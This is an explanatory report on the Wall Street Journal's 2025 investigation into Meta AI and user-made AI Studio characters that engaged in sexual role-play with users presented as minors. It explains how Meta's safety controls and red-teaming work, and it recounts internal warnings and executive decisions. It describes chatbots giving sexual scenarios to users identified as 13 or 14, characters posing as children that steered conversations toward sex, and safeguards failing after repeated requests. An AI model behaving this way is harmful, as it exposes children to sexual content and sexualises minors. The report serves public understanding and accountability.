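# Meta's AI chatbots and sexual role-play with minors: the Wall Street Journal investigation and what followed

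## Meta's chatbots and how their behaviour is controlled

On 26 April 2025 the Wall Street Journal published Jeff Horwitz's *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users*, which reported that chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp would engage in sexual role-play with users who presented themselves as minors, and sometimes steered conversations towards it. The newspaper had held hundreds of test conversations over several months. Meta, which owns the three apps, called the testing manipulative and unrepresentative of ordinary use, but still changed its products.

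### The two products

The Journal's report concerned two products that run on the same technology. Meta AI is a general assistant that answers questions, looks things up, makes pictures and chats. Meta released it in September 2023 as a test version for American users of WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram (*Introducing New AI Experiences Across Our Family of Apps and Devices*, 2023). By the time of the investigation, it was in the apps' search bar and behind a blue and pink circle in the corner of the screen, so people came across it without looking for it.

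An AI character is a chatbot with a name, a personality and a back story. Meta made the first 28 itself and launched them alongside Meta AI. Celebrities let Meta use their faces for some of them. The model Kendall Jenner appeared as "Billie", a loyal companion, and the rapper Snoop Dogg as a "Dungeon Master" who ran adventure games. Meta withdrew the celebrity characters in less than a year, according to the BBC's *Dame Judi Dench and John Cena to voice Meta AI chatbot*.

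In July 2024 Meta launched AI Studio, initially in the United States, to let anyone make, publish and find AI characters (Meta, 2024). Users could keep a character they made private, share it with close friends or make it available to everyone on Instagram, Messenger, WhatsApp and the web. The examples in the announcement were harmless, including a dog that gave encouragement and a talking stress ball.

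In September 2024, Meta added speech to its Meta AI assistant and named five performers whose voices users would be able to choose: Awkwafina, Judi Dench, John Cena, Keegan-Michael Key and Kristen Bell (Meta, 2024). Heise's *Meta AI*, a German report on the investigation, put the number of voices at seven. The Journal's sources said that some of these deals cost as much as seven figures, and that Meta had assured the performers it would keep their voices out of sexually explicit conversations. 404 Media's *Instagram Is Blocking Minors from Accessing Chatbot Platform AI Studio* included the celebrity chatbots among those of AI Studio, but in the Journal's account the chatbot with Cena's voice was Meta AI itself. The difference matters for responsibility because no member of the public had designed Meta AI.

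Meta AI's audience grew quickly. Meta reported more than 400 million monthly users in September 2024, Heise gave 700 million at the time of the investigation, and a May 2025 letter from the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) put the number at nearly a billion. Yet the Journal described chatbots as not yet hugely popular among Meta's three billion users. These accounts can both be true because a monthly count includes anyone who asked the search bar a single question. The count doesn't show how many people used Meta AI or a character as a companion chatbot, meaning mainly for company, friendship or romance, or how many of those people were under 18.

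### Where a company can control a chatbot

A large language model, a program that has learned patterns of language from a great deal of text, composes each of a chatbot's replies from the conversation so far. A company can make some replies more likely than others, block a reply before it reaches the user, and decide which users can talk to which chatbots. Meta has used all three methods, at five places in the system.

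A harmless example, adapted from Meta's *AI Studio Handbook* (2024), shows how each one works. Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Should I invest in crypto?", and the company has decided that its chatbots may explain cryptocurrency to anyone but must not encourage a minor to buy it.

#### Training and the content standards

The decision first has to reach the people who train the model. Meta records such decisions in its content standards, an internal document that tells staff and contractors which chatbot answers are acceptable. The document, titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", runs to more than 200 pages, according to *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*, a Reuters report published in Dawn. Horwitz, who obtained the document, said in Tech Policy Press' *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* that both Meta's employees and the contract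 workers who train the models consult it.

Meta's content standards shape its chatbots indirectly, through training. Meta's *Parents Guide to Generative AI* simplifies this, saying that the standards "tell a generative AI model what it can and cannot produce". Meta's *Building Generative AI Responsibly*, a technical account from September 2023, describes the process in more detail. People read the model's answers and label those that are safe under company policy. Their labels train a second program, a reward model, to score new answers, and engineers then adjust the chatbot to produce more answers that score well. Meta used a separate reward model for helpfulness because the two aims can conflict: an answer that does exactly what the user asked may be very helpful but unsafe.

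In the example, a labeller sees an answer that urges a 14-year-old to buy cryptocurrency, checks it against the standards and withholds the "safe" label. After many such judgements, the chatbot will usually only explain what cryptocurrency is. Training cannot guarantee this, and Meta itself claimed only that training makes bad answers "less likely".

Training also works as well for a bad rule as for a good one. If the standards allow a kind of answer, labellers approve it and the chatbot learns to give it. This matters for everything the Journal found, because Meta had exempted romantic role-play, its term for acted-out romantic scenes between user and chatbot, from its ban on explicit content. An objectionable reply might therefore mean that the controls had failed, or that someone had decided to allow such replies.

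#### Instructions

A model also receives written instructions along with the user's message. Those that apply to a whole conversation form the system prompt, which Meta's technical account compares to a lens through which the model interprets the user's requests. Meta writes this text for Meta AI. For an AI character, the maker writes much of it by filling in a description, a set of instructions and some sample replies. The handbook suggests the line "You REFUSE to discuss cryptocurrency", together with a sample reply that changes the subject. A character with that line should decline to discuss cryptocurrency whether the user is 14 or 40.

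The same box can steer a character towards a subject as easily as away from it, and anyone may be typing in it. As a check on this, Meta put characters meant for close friends or for everyone in a review queue before they appeared. If the maker later changed a character, the old version stayed up until Meta approved the new one. A character that only its maker could see did not have to go through publication.

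#### Filters

Filters work during the conversation. Meta's technical account describes classifiers, programs that sort messages into permitted and forbidden, which check both the user's messages and the model's replies. When a classifier detects a likely violation, the system discards the reply before the user sees it and sends a pre-written one instead. Filters can catch violations that training failed to prevent, but they check only for what the policy forbids, so they can't make up for gaps in the policy.

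At launch, Meta presented these first three controls as enough for all users. *Building Generative AI Features Responsibly* (Meta, 2023) described making chatbots less likely to give responses that are "inappropriate for all ages". In October 2023, Meta told Edward Markey, a US senator who had asked about young users, that the features were open to people aged 13 and over and that it routinely retrained its models to suit that whole age range (Meta, 2023). Under this approach, a chatbot doesn't need to know a user's age, because it may not produce anything unfit for a 13-year-old. The approach stops working once Meta allows adults content that minors must not have, because the controls then depend on telling adults from minors.

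#### Limits by account type

The service can use the age on an account to decide which chatbots will open and which version of Meta AI will answer. For example, it can give a teenager who asks about crypto a version that only explains the subject, and block a character posing as a stock trader. *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025) described a limit of this type, under which teenagers could talk only to a small group of characters on subjects such as education, sports and hobbies. Unlike training, such a limit does not depend on the model's judgement, because a teenager cannot start a conversation with a blocked character.

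It does depend on the age being right. A 16-year-old who gave a false birthday at sign-up gets the adult version of everything.

#### Age assurance

Age assurance is any method of establishing or estimating a user's age. Meta accepts identity documents or an age estimate from Yoti, a company whose service analyzes the user's face. It requires one of these in cases such as a user trying to change a birthday from under 18 to over 18. For everyone else, it relies largely on prediction. *Meta’s $18 billion settlement bets on AI* (Ortutay, 2026) lists some of the clues: posts about birthdays or school, what a person likes or lingers on, who their friends are, and when they log in. Someone who is offline during school hours is probably of school age. If these clues outweigh the adult birthday on the 16-year-old's account, Meta moves the account to teen settings, and the user gets the teen answer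 to their next question about crypto.

Ortutay points out that this is not verification. Software can often estimate an age well, but it cannot confirm a date of birth, and a 17-year-old and a 19-year-old may behave similarly online. The method was also new when the Journal published in April 2025. Instagram announced its use in the United States that same month, according to *Working with Parents and New Technology to Enroll More Teens* (2025), and Facebook followed there in May 2026, according to Meta's *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* (2026).

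### Registered age and stated age

A user's age can mean either their registered age or their stated age. The registered age is the one on the account, normally taken from the birthday the user entered. The stated age is the one the user gives in the conversation, for example by writing "I'm 14" or naming a school grade.

The system handles a user's registered age separately from the age they state in a chat. The registered age is stored in a database, and Meta's software can read it before the first message. The stated age is text in the conversation. The model may refer to it later, but it need not have any other effect unless engineers have trained the model to respond differently to it, or have built something that reports it to the part of the service that manages accounts. So a chatbot can talk about a user's school grade while the service still treats the account as an adult's. A company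 can also hold a 13-year-old's correct birthday and never use it to decide how the chatbot should answer.

In the Journal's early tests, Meta AI engaged in sexual role-play even with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Meta then made a stricter version for teen accounts, but Meta AI still often allowed such scenes with users who merely said they were underage.

A company has some reason to distrust a stated age, because adults joke, quote other people and write fiction with young characters. It would be a mistake to reclassify an account over one sentence. But if a user says they are a minor, the chatbot can believe them for that conversation and decline the role-play without reclassifying the account. Little is lost if the user is actually an adult.

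Age checks don't help when an adult talks to a character that presents itself as a minor, because the user is an adult and the account correctly lists an adult age. Only the content standards, the character's instructions, the review before publication and the filters can prevent that conversation.

Companies look for such gaps by red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. Meta's testers spent thousands of hours on it before the 2023 launch, and the risks they covered included sexually explicit content. A successful attempt proves that a failure is possible, but it does not measure how often ordinary users run into it.

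### Main events, 2023 to 2026

- September 2023: Meta launches Meta AI and its first 28 characters; Senator Markey writes to the company.
- 25 October 2023: Meta replies to Markey.
- 29 July 2024: Meta opens AI Studio in the United States.
- September 2024: Meta announces the celebrity voices.
- January 2025: The Wall Street Journal begins its tests.
- 26 April 2025: The Journal publishes its investigation.
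- Days later: Instagram blocks minors from AI Studio.
- 29 April 2025: Members of the U.S. Senate write to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive.
- 14 August 2025: Reuters reports on the content standards.
- 17 October 2025: Meta announces parental controls for AI characters.
- 23 January 2026: Meta announces a pause in teenagers' access to AI characters.
- March 2026: A New Mexico jury orders Meta to pay $375 million, as Huamani and Schuettler (2026) recount in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*.
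- 6 August 2026: A New Mexico judge orders a further $567 million and restrictions on chatbots.
- 10 August 2026: Meta ends the creation and editing of AI characters.
- 26 August 2026: Meta agrees to settle with 48 states, as Ortutay, Chan and Huamani report in *Meta Reaches $18B Settlement With States*.
- October 2026: New York and California enact child-safety laws for AI, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Child Safety Sparks Laws and Lawsuits*.

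## What the Wall Street Journal tested and found

The Journal's reporters began testing Meta's chatbots after learning that people inside the company doubted whether it was doing enough to protect minors. *Meta’s celebrity-voiced chatbots allegedly engaged in sexually explicit conversations with minors* (Ha, 2025) describes hundreds of conversations over several months, some with Meta AI and others with user-made characters. The Journal's podcast episode on the investigation, *The Battle Within Meta Over Chatbot Safety*, reports that the chatbots would take part in graphic romantic role-play, "even with young users".

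### How the reporters tested the chatbots

The reporters set up test accounts to pose as different types of users of different ages, according to Gizmodo's *Meta’s AI Chatbots Can Have Sexual Conversations with Underage Users*. Some were Instagram accounts registered to 13-year-olds. In other conversations, the account had an adult age, but the reporter told the chatbot that the user was a minor. Reporters also talked as adults to characters that presented themselves as children or teenagers.

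The Express Tribune's *Meta’s celebrity chatbots under fire for inappropriate chats with minors* (2025) mentions testers posing as users as young as 13 and 14. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, also describes a romantic role-play in which Meta AI addressed the user as a 12-year-old boy.

The Journal took its findings to Meta before publishing. Meta then changed some of its controls, and the reporters tested the chatbots again. A result from the early tests can therefore be out of date for one kind of account but still hold for another.

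The Journal did not publish full transcripts, a count of conversations for each kind of account, or a failure rate. It had good reason to withhold some of the text, because the most serious passages were sexual material about a child. Information Age notes that the newspaper left out the scene it called graphic. But counts would not have exposed any of that material, and without them a reader can't tell how typical the examples are. If the reporters held 300 conversations, for instance, the same few examples could have come from 250 that turned sexual or from 25. For most of the examples, a reader also can't check how much the reporter had written before the chatbot's reply or who first brought up sex.

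### The four situations

News coverage of the investigation often mixed findings from quite different conversations. The findings fall into four groups, depending on the user's registered age, the age the user stated, and whether the chatbot was Meta AI or a character.

#### A. A teen account talks to Meta AI

In the early tests, Meta AI took part in sexual role-play with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Heise points out that teen accounts were supposed to have stricter protections.

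This is the hardest finding for Meta to blame on someone else, because Meta itself wrote the chatbot's instructions and the account listed a child's age.

Six members of the House of Representatives described the Journal's findings in a letter included in *U.S. Rep. Kathy Castor Leads Colleagues in Urging Meta Halt Deployment*, a release from Castor's office. According to the letter, some chatbots carried on after acknowledging that the user was underage, and some worked the user's age into the scenario and discussed how to keep it from the user's parents.

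This is also the situation that Meta changed most before publication. TechSpot, a technology news site, says that teen accounts received a separate version of Meta AI that limited role-play to kissing, but Heise says that minors' accounts could no longer have romantic conversations with Meta AI at all. TechSpot's account is more specific, and if it is right, Meta had limited romantic role-play for teenagers but had not banned it.

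#### B. A user on an adult account says they are a minor

In the example that most outlets repeated, Meta AI spoke in John Cena's voice to a user who claimed to be a 14-year-old girl. The chatbot asked the user to confirm that she wanted to go on, then described a graphic sexual scenario.

Sources differ on how the chatbot got her age. Engadget's *Meta’s AI chatbots were reportedly able to engage in sexual conversations* refers to an account labelled as a 14-year-old's, which would make this another failure with a teen account. Information Age and the South Carolina Attorney General, whose May 2025 letter to Meta cites the Journal's article line by line, both describe a user who identified as 14, which better fits an age stated in the chat. The difference determines whether the failure was in the protections on teen accounts or in the training and filters that should have responded to what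 the user said.

Meta's changes did much less for users who claimed to be underage. TechSpot reports that in tests after the changes, Meta AI still often allowed romantic scenarios with these users. In one, it played a track coach in a relationship with a middle-school student. Meta AI sometimes refused such requests or suggested something innocent, but often allowed them later in the conversation.

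The model used the stated age in composing the scene, so a missing age can't explain these replies. Its training had not made it stop reliably when given that age, and no filter caught the replies.

#### C. A teen account talks to an AI character

The published evidence is thinnest on what an account registered to a teenager could open. The South Carolina Attorney General's letter says that some characters presented as adults engaged in sexual role-play with users who identified as children, but that describes the age users claimed, not the age registered on their accounts.

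The timing of Meta's restrictions is also unclear. According to TechSpot, Meta had barred registered teen accounts from user-created characters before the Journal published, after employees lobbied for the change. But 404 Media reported that Instagram blocked minors from AI Studio some days after publication. Both can be true if Meta decided first and the block reached Instagram later, but neither outlet confirms this.

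The Journal's findings are good evidence that a character would not have protected a teenager who reached it, but weaker evidence of how many teenagers could reach one in April 2025.

#### D. An adult talks to a character presented as a minor

TechSpot says the vast majority of the user-made characters the Journal reviewed would engage in sexual scenarios with adults. The problem was the characters that presented themselves as children; sexual role-play with adult users may otherwise be no more than adult entertainment.

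One chatbot had the persona of a 12-year-old boy and promised not to tell his parents if the user wanted to date him, according to Gizmodo. Another posed as an eighth-grade girl, usually 13 or 14 years old in the United States, and engaged in sexual role-play with a tester who claimed to be a middle-school principal.

In a third conversation, a Journal reporter in Oakland, California, talked to a character that claimed to be a high-school junior from the same city. The character suggested meeting at a real café nearby. The reporter then said he was 43, and the character responded with a romantic scenario between them.

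Some characters brought up sex before the user did. TechSpot and Gizmodo both say the eighth-grade character actively steered the conversation towards sex, and TechSpot says the same of the 12-year-old character. Engadget reports that Meta AI and user-made characters both did this, though the most detailed examples concern the characters.

The eighth-grade character had passed Meta's review before publication. The Journal showed Meta transcripts in which the character encouraged sexual fantasies about a child and an adult in authority, but it was still available two months later.

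This was partly a matter of policy. TechSpot reports that Meta continued to let adult accounts engage in romantic role-play with characters who described themselves as high-school age, so a reviewer who found such a character might have had no rule to enforce.

No child takes part in these conversations, so the possible harm differs from that in the other three situations. The attorneys general who signed the South Carolina letter argued that adults could use the characters to practise grooming, which means winning a child's trust to abuse them. The Journal's tests showed that the characters were available and that Meta had approved them, but did not examine whether talking to such a character makes an adult more dangerous to real children.

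### Replies that described the conduct as a crime

In another conversation with Meta AI in Cena's voice, the scenario involved a sexual encounter between Cena and a 17-year-old fan. The tester asked what would happen if a police officer walked in. The chatbot described the officer arresting Cena for statutory rape, followed by the end of his wrestling career and the loss of his sponsors.

The South Carolina Attorney General's letter said of this reply that the chatbot had "demonstrated its awareness" that the behaviour was wrong and illegal. Nusca (2025), in *Meta changes AI chatbots after report reveals they’re happy to make things*, wrote more cautiously that the bots "seemed aware" of this.

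The reply does not establish that the chatbot understood it was doing wrong and continued anyway. The tester had introduced the police officer, and a language model asked to continue that story will probably write an arrest, because arrests follow in similar stories.

The reply connected the fan's age with a specific crime and its consequences, though the tester had not named the offence. So the model had learned enough about the law to recognise the scenario as criminal. Engineers could have trained it to refuse on that basis, but whatever training it had did not make it refuse in this conversation. The track-coach scene is similar, since the chatbot, speaking as the coach, warned the student that they needed to be careful.

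### The celebrity voices and Disney's demand

Cena's voice drew attention to the investigation and raised a question about what Meta had promised the performers. Limits on the use of their voices had been in dispute before the product existed. In August 2024, *Meta bids millions for celebrity voices in AI race* (Shaw, 2024) reported that talks with some of the actors' representatives had stopped and started many times. Meta wanted the right to put the voices to many uses within a single project for a fixed term, while the representatives wanted stricter limits. Shaw's sources said that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA had agreed on terms with Meta, and that Meta had discussed a chatbot that could be either an assistant or a friend.

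When Meta announced the voices that September, CNN (2024) explained that users would hear an artificial intelligence chatbot that sounded like the actors in real-time conversation. An actor who records an advertisement can read the script first and turn it down, but the chatbot composes each sentence during the conversation, so the actor cannot object before the user hears it. Any promise to the performers about content was therefore difficult to keep and depended on the controls on the chatbot's words.

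Accounts of the promise differ slightly. The Journal's sources described assurances that Meta would keep the voices out of sexually explicit conversations. Jackson (2025), in *Meta’s AI Chatbots Using Celebrities’ Voices Had Explicit Chats With Reporters*, describes an assurance that there would be safeguards against it. Nusca says the contracts restricted such use. If Meta promised only safeguards, it could have kept its word even if they later failed. A contract that forbade the use would give the actors a clearer complaint. The contracts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether Meta breached them. Cena and Kristen Bell had not commented publicly when Information Age published its report.

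Disney's separate complaint concerned its character Princess Anna, whom Bell plays in *Frozen*. In the role-play with the 12-year-old boy, Meta AI used Bell's voice and spoke as Anna. Bell could license her voice to Meta but not the character, which belongs to Disney. A chatbot that will play any part can combine the two even if no one at Meta planned it.

Disney told the Journal that it "did not, and would never, authorize" the use of its characters in inappropriate scenarios, and was disturbed that minors in particular might have had access to such content. It had demanded that Meta immediately stop the "harmful misuse of our intellectual property". Meta sharply restricted explicit audio in the licensed voices before the Journal published.

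Five months later, Disney made a similar demand of Character.AI, a company that offers personalised chatbots. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) describes a letter from late September 2025 in which Disney ordered the company to stop using Disney characters. The letter cited research by two campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, which had found grooming and sexual exploitation in conversations with accounts registered to children. According to Axios, Disney was concerned about lasting damage to its brand as well as money. Copyright gave Disney a ground for these demands that did not depend on any law about chatbots and children. But it protects only characters that somebody owns, so a studio could not use it to object to an invented schoolgirl on AI Studio.

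### Meta's objection

Meta objected to the tests but, as Nusca observes, did not deny that its products had behaved as the Journal described. A spokesperson called the use the Journal described "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". Meta also called the testing "manipulative and unrepresentative of how most users engage with AI companions", but said it had nonetheless taken further measures against people who wanted to "spend hours manipulating our products into extreme use cases". According to Engadget, the company also denied neglecting safeguards.

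There is a serious argument that the Journal discovered what determined adults can get a chatbot to write, but very little about what teenagers ordinarily experience with chatbots on Instagram. Each reply depends on what came before it, so the user is partly responsible for where a role-play ends up. The reporters were adults who knew what they were looking for and had months to find it, and almost any chatbot that talks freely will produce something objectionable for a person who tries hard enough. Their hundreds of conversations are a tiny number beside those of several hundred million monthly users, and a newspaper naturally prints the worst. Without transcripts, no outsider can check how hard the reporters pushed.

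The argument is highly relevant to how often real minors have these conversations, but has little bearing on whether the chatbots are capable of them.

#### Whether the chatbots can do this

The Journal got both Meta AI and chatbot characters to engage in sexual role-play with users presented as minors, and Meta did not dispute the conversations. One clear case is enough to show that a control can fail, regardless of who prompts it.

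The result still counts if the user deliberately worked to get it, because age limits exist largely to stop minors who want the restricted content. A curious 14-year-old may well ask a chatbot for a sexual scene and ask again after a refusal, and the safeguard has to work for that user. Gizmodo also argues that some people were probably trying to use the chatbots this way, given how large the market for sexual chatbots had become.

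The finding about the controls would stand even if a teenager would give up sooner than a reporter, as Meta might argue. That possibility affects only how often the problem occurs.

#### How often it happens to real minors

The Journal has no figure for how often the chatbots gave minors sexual content. Ha reports that Meta estimated it made up 0.02% of the responses, or one in 5,000, that Meta AI and AI Studio gave to users under 18 in a 30-day period.

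The figure fits poorly with the word "hypothetical", because by Meta's own estimate, users under 18 were receiving some sexual content. It is unclear how serious that content was, because the figure was published without a definition of sexual content. It might include factual answers about sexual health, or leave out romantic scenes that Meta's rules did not count as explicit.

Meta's percentage is also a poor guide to how many teenagers received sexual responses. Suppose that 10,000 teenagers each receive 100 responses in a month, for a total of one million. At 0.02%, 200 of those responses are sexual. If each went to a different teenager, 2% of the teenagers would have received one. If they came in role-plays of 20 responses, each with a different teenager, only ten teenagers, or 0.1%, would have been involved, but each would have had a long sexual conversation. Among ten million teenagers,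 the same rates would mean 200,000 were affected in the first case and 10,000 in the second.

The percentage can also look small because the total includes answers to homework questions and searches. The more of these there are, the smaller the sexual share becomes, even if the number of sexual conversations stays the same. A figure for teenagers who used a chatbot as a companion would be more useful.

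Meta's count probably misses some minors, because Meta could include only users its systems had identified as under 18. If Meta went by the age on the account, a 15-year-old whose account listed an adult's birth date was counted as an adult. Meta's new limits on teen accounts do not reach that teenager either. The count would also exclude adults who talked to characters presented as children.

Meta may be right that such conversations were rare among the responses it counted, but it gave too little detail for anyone else to check its estimate, and the Journal's tests can neither confirm nor refute it. Meta may well also be right that the tests did not represent "most users", though the Journal had not said that they did. If a very large number of teenagers use a chatbot, many teenagers could be having sexual conversations with it even if they are a very small share of the total.

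#### What the objection does not meet

Some of the Journal's evidence does not depend on the reporters' persistence, because the character steered the conversation towards sex on its own. The user chose to open the character, and its name or description may have hinted at what would follow, but a user who only replies to what comes next is not spending hours manipulating the product.

Members of the public had made the characters, and Meta had approved them, before the reporters found them. In their letters, the South Carolina Attorney General says that Meta recommended the user-made companions in the tests as "popular", and the House members say that some of Meta's most popular companions impersonated children and teenagers. Neither letter gives the number of users. Still, this use is hard to call hypothetical, because people had built characters for it and the service was recommending such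 characters to others.

Meta's own staff had reached a similar result by red teaming. Jackson quotes an internal note in which staff described multiple examples of the AI breaking its rules "within a few prompts", even when the tester had claimed to be 13. Red teaming is artificial by design, so the note measures ordinary use no better than the Journal's tests do. But the staff needed only a few prompts, not hours, to produce these failures, and their job was to find faults for Meta rather than a story for a newspaper.

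One character remained available for two months after the Journal showed Meta the transcripts. Whatever one thinks of how the reporters obtained them, Meta could have read them and judged the character for itself.

Romance was also not a marginal use of Meta's companions, which weakens the claim that the tests were unrepresentative. People familiar with the work told the Journal that companionship, often with romantic undertones, remained the main use despite Meta's efforts to encourage travel planning and homework help, according to TechSpot. In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz, who led the investigation and had since moved to Reuters, told Tech Policy Press that flirting was built into Meta's digital companions. "It's hard to have a conversation that doesn't spiral in that direction," he said, unless the user objects. His impression isn't independent confirmation, since Meta was criticising his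 own methods, and he was describing the companions, not Meta AI as people use it to look things up.

The objection applies most strongly to the best-known scenes. In the conversation about the 17-year-old fan, the tester directed the scenario and introduced the police officer, which few teenagers are likely to do. The findings about characters that presented themselves as children attracted fewer headlines, but they depended less on what the tester did and are harder for Meta to dismiss.

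## What Meta's staff warned and what its executives decided

Employees had warned Meta about most of these problems before the Journal's reporters found them. Staff in several departments objected to sexual role-play, to characters that posed as minors and to teenagers' access to companion chatbots. Executives accepted some of their proposals and rejected others. Meta and the state of New Mexico disagree about how much Mark Zuckerberg was personally responsible for these decisions.

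The evidence comes mainly from two sources. The Wall Street Journal spoke to unnamed people who had worked on the chatbots or knew of the decisions. New Mexico's attorney general later obtained internal emails and messages through a lawsuit against Meta, and these became public on 26 January 2026. Jeff Horwitz reported on both, the second time for Reuters, in an article carried by DZRH News as *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). He notes that the documents cited in the state's filing include no messages or memos written by Zuckerberg, so the public evidence of what Zuckerberg wanted comes mainly from other people's accounts.

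### The Defcon contest and the exemption for romantic role-play

Meta at first set strict limits on racy conversation with its chatbots, while start-ups were releasing companion chatbots that produced sexual images and dialogue on request. The limits suited a company that depended on advertising and allowed users of all ages.

At Defcon 2023, a large hacker conference, contestants competed to make several companies' chatbots misbehave. Meta's chatbot was far less likely to misbehave than its rivals', but it was also more boring. After the conference, according to the Journal, product managers told the safety team that Zuckerberg had complained about its caution.

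Meta then loosened its limits by exempting romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. The rules now allowed passages in romantic scenes that they still prohibited in ordinary conversations.

All of this rests on unnamed sources, who were better placed to know some parts than others. Employees who worked on the chatbots would know that the rule had changed, and Meta was still offering romantic role-play to adults when the Journal published its report. Zuckerberg's complaint is less certain because managers passed it on to staff, and people familiar with the episode described it to the newspaper. A manager trying to persuade a reluctant team also has a reason to cite the chief executive.

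The Journal doesn't date the exemption, so it is unclear whether Meta had already made it when it wrote to Senator Markey in October 2023, assuring him that its models were suitable for everyone aged 13 and over. The exemption is hard to reconcile with that assurance.

Staff warned that the change would give adults access to sexualised characters presented as minors, and give minors access to chatbots that would take part in sexual role-play. The Journal later found both in its tests.

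One employee raised a broader objection, writing that the effects on mental health of close ties to fictional chatbots were still largely unknown and that Meta should not be testing them on "youth whose brains are still not fully developed". The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the New Mexico judge's ruling in the state's lawsuit, quotes Meta's own research on brain development, an internal presentation from May 2020 called "Teen Fundamentals". It described the teenage brain as about 80% mature, with the remainder in the frontal cortex, which handles judgement, planning and foresight. The presentation predates Meta's chatbots, but it shows that the employee's point about development was not new to the company.

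### The objections of Ravi Sinha and Antigone Davis

New Mexico's lawsuit, filed in December 2023, originally concerned Meta's social media feeds and the protection of children from adult predators. When the state asked for chatbot records in 2025, Meta objected that chatbots were outside the case and that producing the records four months before trial was "entirely infeasible". Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) reports that the state won the dispute at a hearing on 7 November. Without that ruling, the public might know about the decisions of early 2024 only from unnamed sources.

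The earliest of the emails is from January 2024, about six months before Meta opened AI Studio to the American public. Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not believe it was "advisable or defensible" to create and market a product that made "U18 romantic AI's" for adults. Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, replied that safety staff should push to stop adults from creating romantic companions presented as minors, because "it sexualizes minors".

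These emails are the most direct evidence in the record. Both writers were senior and named, and they were writing to a colleague well before the chatbots became a public controversy. The emails show that the people responsible for child safety had identified the problem of adults and underage characters early enough for Meta to act before the launch. They don't show what happened to the objection higher up, and they cover what adults could do with the chatbots rather than what teenagers could access. Neither writer responded to Reuters' requests for comment.

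### What colleagues reported that Zuckerberg wanted

In a February 2024 message, a sender whose name is redacted told colleagues that Zuckerberg believed companion chatbots should not have "explicit" conversations with at least younger teenagers, and that adults should not be able to interact with "U18 AIs for romance ...". If that account is accurate, Zuckerberg agreed with Sinha and Davis on the point they had raised a month earlier.

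According to a meeting summary dated 20 February 2024 and reported by DZRH News, Zuckerberg wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to let adults have "racier conversation on topics like sex". He thought Meta should frame its position around "general principles of choice and non-censorship".

The redacted message and the meeting summary are both colleagues' accounts. A meeting summary is usually better evidence than a remark relayed in a chat, because other attendees can correct it, but it still condenses what someone said into a few phrases. The phrase "less restrictive than proposed" is hard to interpret without the proposal Zuckerberg was responding to, because it could describe rejecting a modest safeguard or rejecting a plan to ban romance for everybody.

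The line about racier conversation refers to adults, which helps Meta's case. But a looser rule for adults also applies to minors whose accounts list an adult birthday.

### Parental controls and Nick Clegg's email

In March 2024 two employees discussed a proposal to let parents switch the chatbots off. One wrote that "we" had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", but that the leaders of the generative AI group had pushed back, "stating Mark decision". The exchange also mentioned that staff were working on "Romance AI chatbots" that Meta would allow for users under 18.

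The employee was in a position to know that the group's leaders had refused and had cited Zuckerberg's decision as the reason. But the employee may have known only from those leaders whether Zuckerberg had made that decision, and why. The leaders could have reported his position accurately, or they could have presented his general preference for fewer limits as a decision about this particular limit.

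The plan for romantic chatbots does not necessarily contradict the February message, which ruled out only "explicit" conversations, and only for "at least younger teens". A chatbot that flirted with a 14-year-old, or had explicit conversations with a 17-year-old, might have complied, depending on how Meta defined those words. Reuters later found the same distinction in Meta's content standards, which allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child until Meta removed the passage, calling it an error.

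Nick Clegg, who led global policy at Meta until early 2025, wrote in an email, which Reuters quotes without a date, that the company's approach to sexualised companions was unwise. He worried that sexual interactions could become the dominant use among teenagers. "Is that really what we want these products to be known for," he asked, adding that a backlash from society was inevitable.

Clegg's email is a named executive's own words, like those of Sinha and Davis, but it is a forecast. It contains no data on what teenagers were doing and does not identify who had made the decisions he disliked. It matters because it shows that the objections had reached the top of the company and came from an executive whose job was to anticipate how governments and the public would react.

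### The late 2024 bar on teen accounts

Later in 2024, safety staff narrowed their demands, asking Meta to stop characters from impersonating minors and to remove minors' access to chatbots capable of sexual role-play. People familiar with the discussions told the Journal that ending romantic conversation altogether was not an option because of Zuckerberg's urgings.

According to the same account, Zuckerberg was reluctant to add limits for teenagers and initially vetoed a proposal to restrict companion chatbots to older teens. Staff kept lobbying and brought in more senior executives. Late in 2024 he approved a rule that barred registered teen accounts from user-created characters. For those characters, the rule was stricter than the vetoed proposal because it also excluded 16- and 17-year-olds.

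The evidence for Zuckerberg's approval is better than the evidence for the Defcon episode, because the Journal cites documents from the time as well as employees. A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards, which is not a denial that Meta adopted the rule.

The Journal does not say when the rule took effect. If Instagram blocked minors from AI Studio only after publication, as 404 Media reported, teenagers may have had access to some characters for months after Zuckerberg agreed to block it.

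The rule gave staff only part of what they had asked for. Meta AI remained open to everyone aged 13 and over. It could also engage in sexual role-play, and in January 2025, soon after Zuckerberg's decision, it still did so with test accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The rule also did not stop adults from using characters that presented themselves as schoolchildren. Leaders of the generative AI group said they were comfortable with the balance between use and propriety, which frustrated safety staff.

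Meta had told parents little that would have helped them fill the gap. Its guide for parents described its generative AI tools as "available to everyone" and did not mention companionship or romantic role-play. Parents also had no way to switch these features off.

### The reasons for looser rules

Employees familiar with Zuckerberg's remarks said he argued that Meta risked missing the next change in social media. They quoted him as saying, "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this." In autumn 2024 he criticised managers for being slow to make the chatbots more like people. He asked why a character could not use details from a person's profile in conversation, message its creator first or join a video call, as a friend might. He also asked why the chatbots needed such strict limits.

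He made a milder version of the argument at a company meeting in January 2025. He told staff that Meta had at first dismissed short videos like TikTok's as not social enough, and that it should not take such a narrow view of Facebook and Instagram again.

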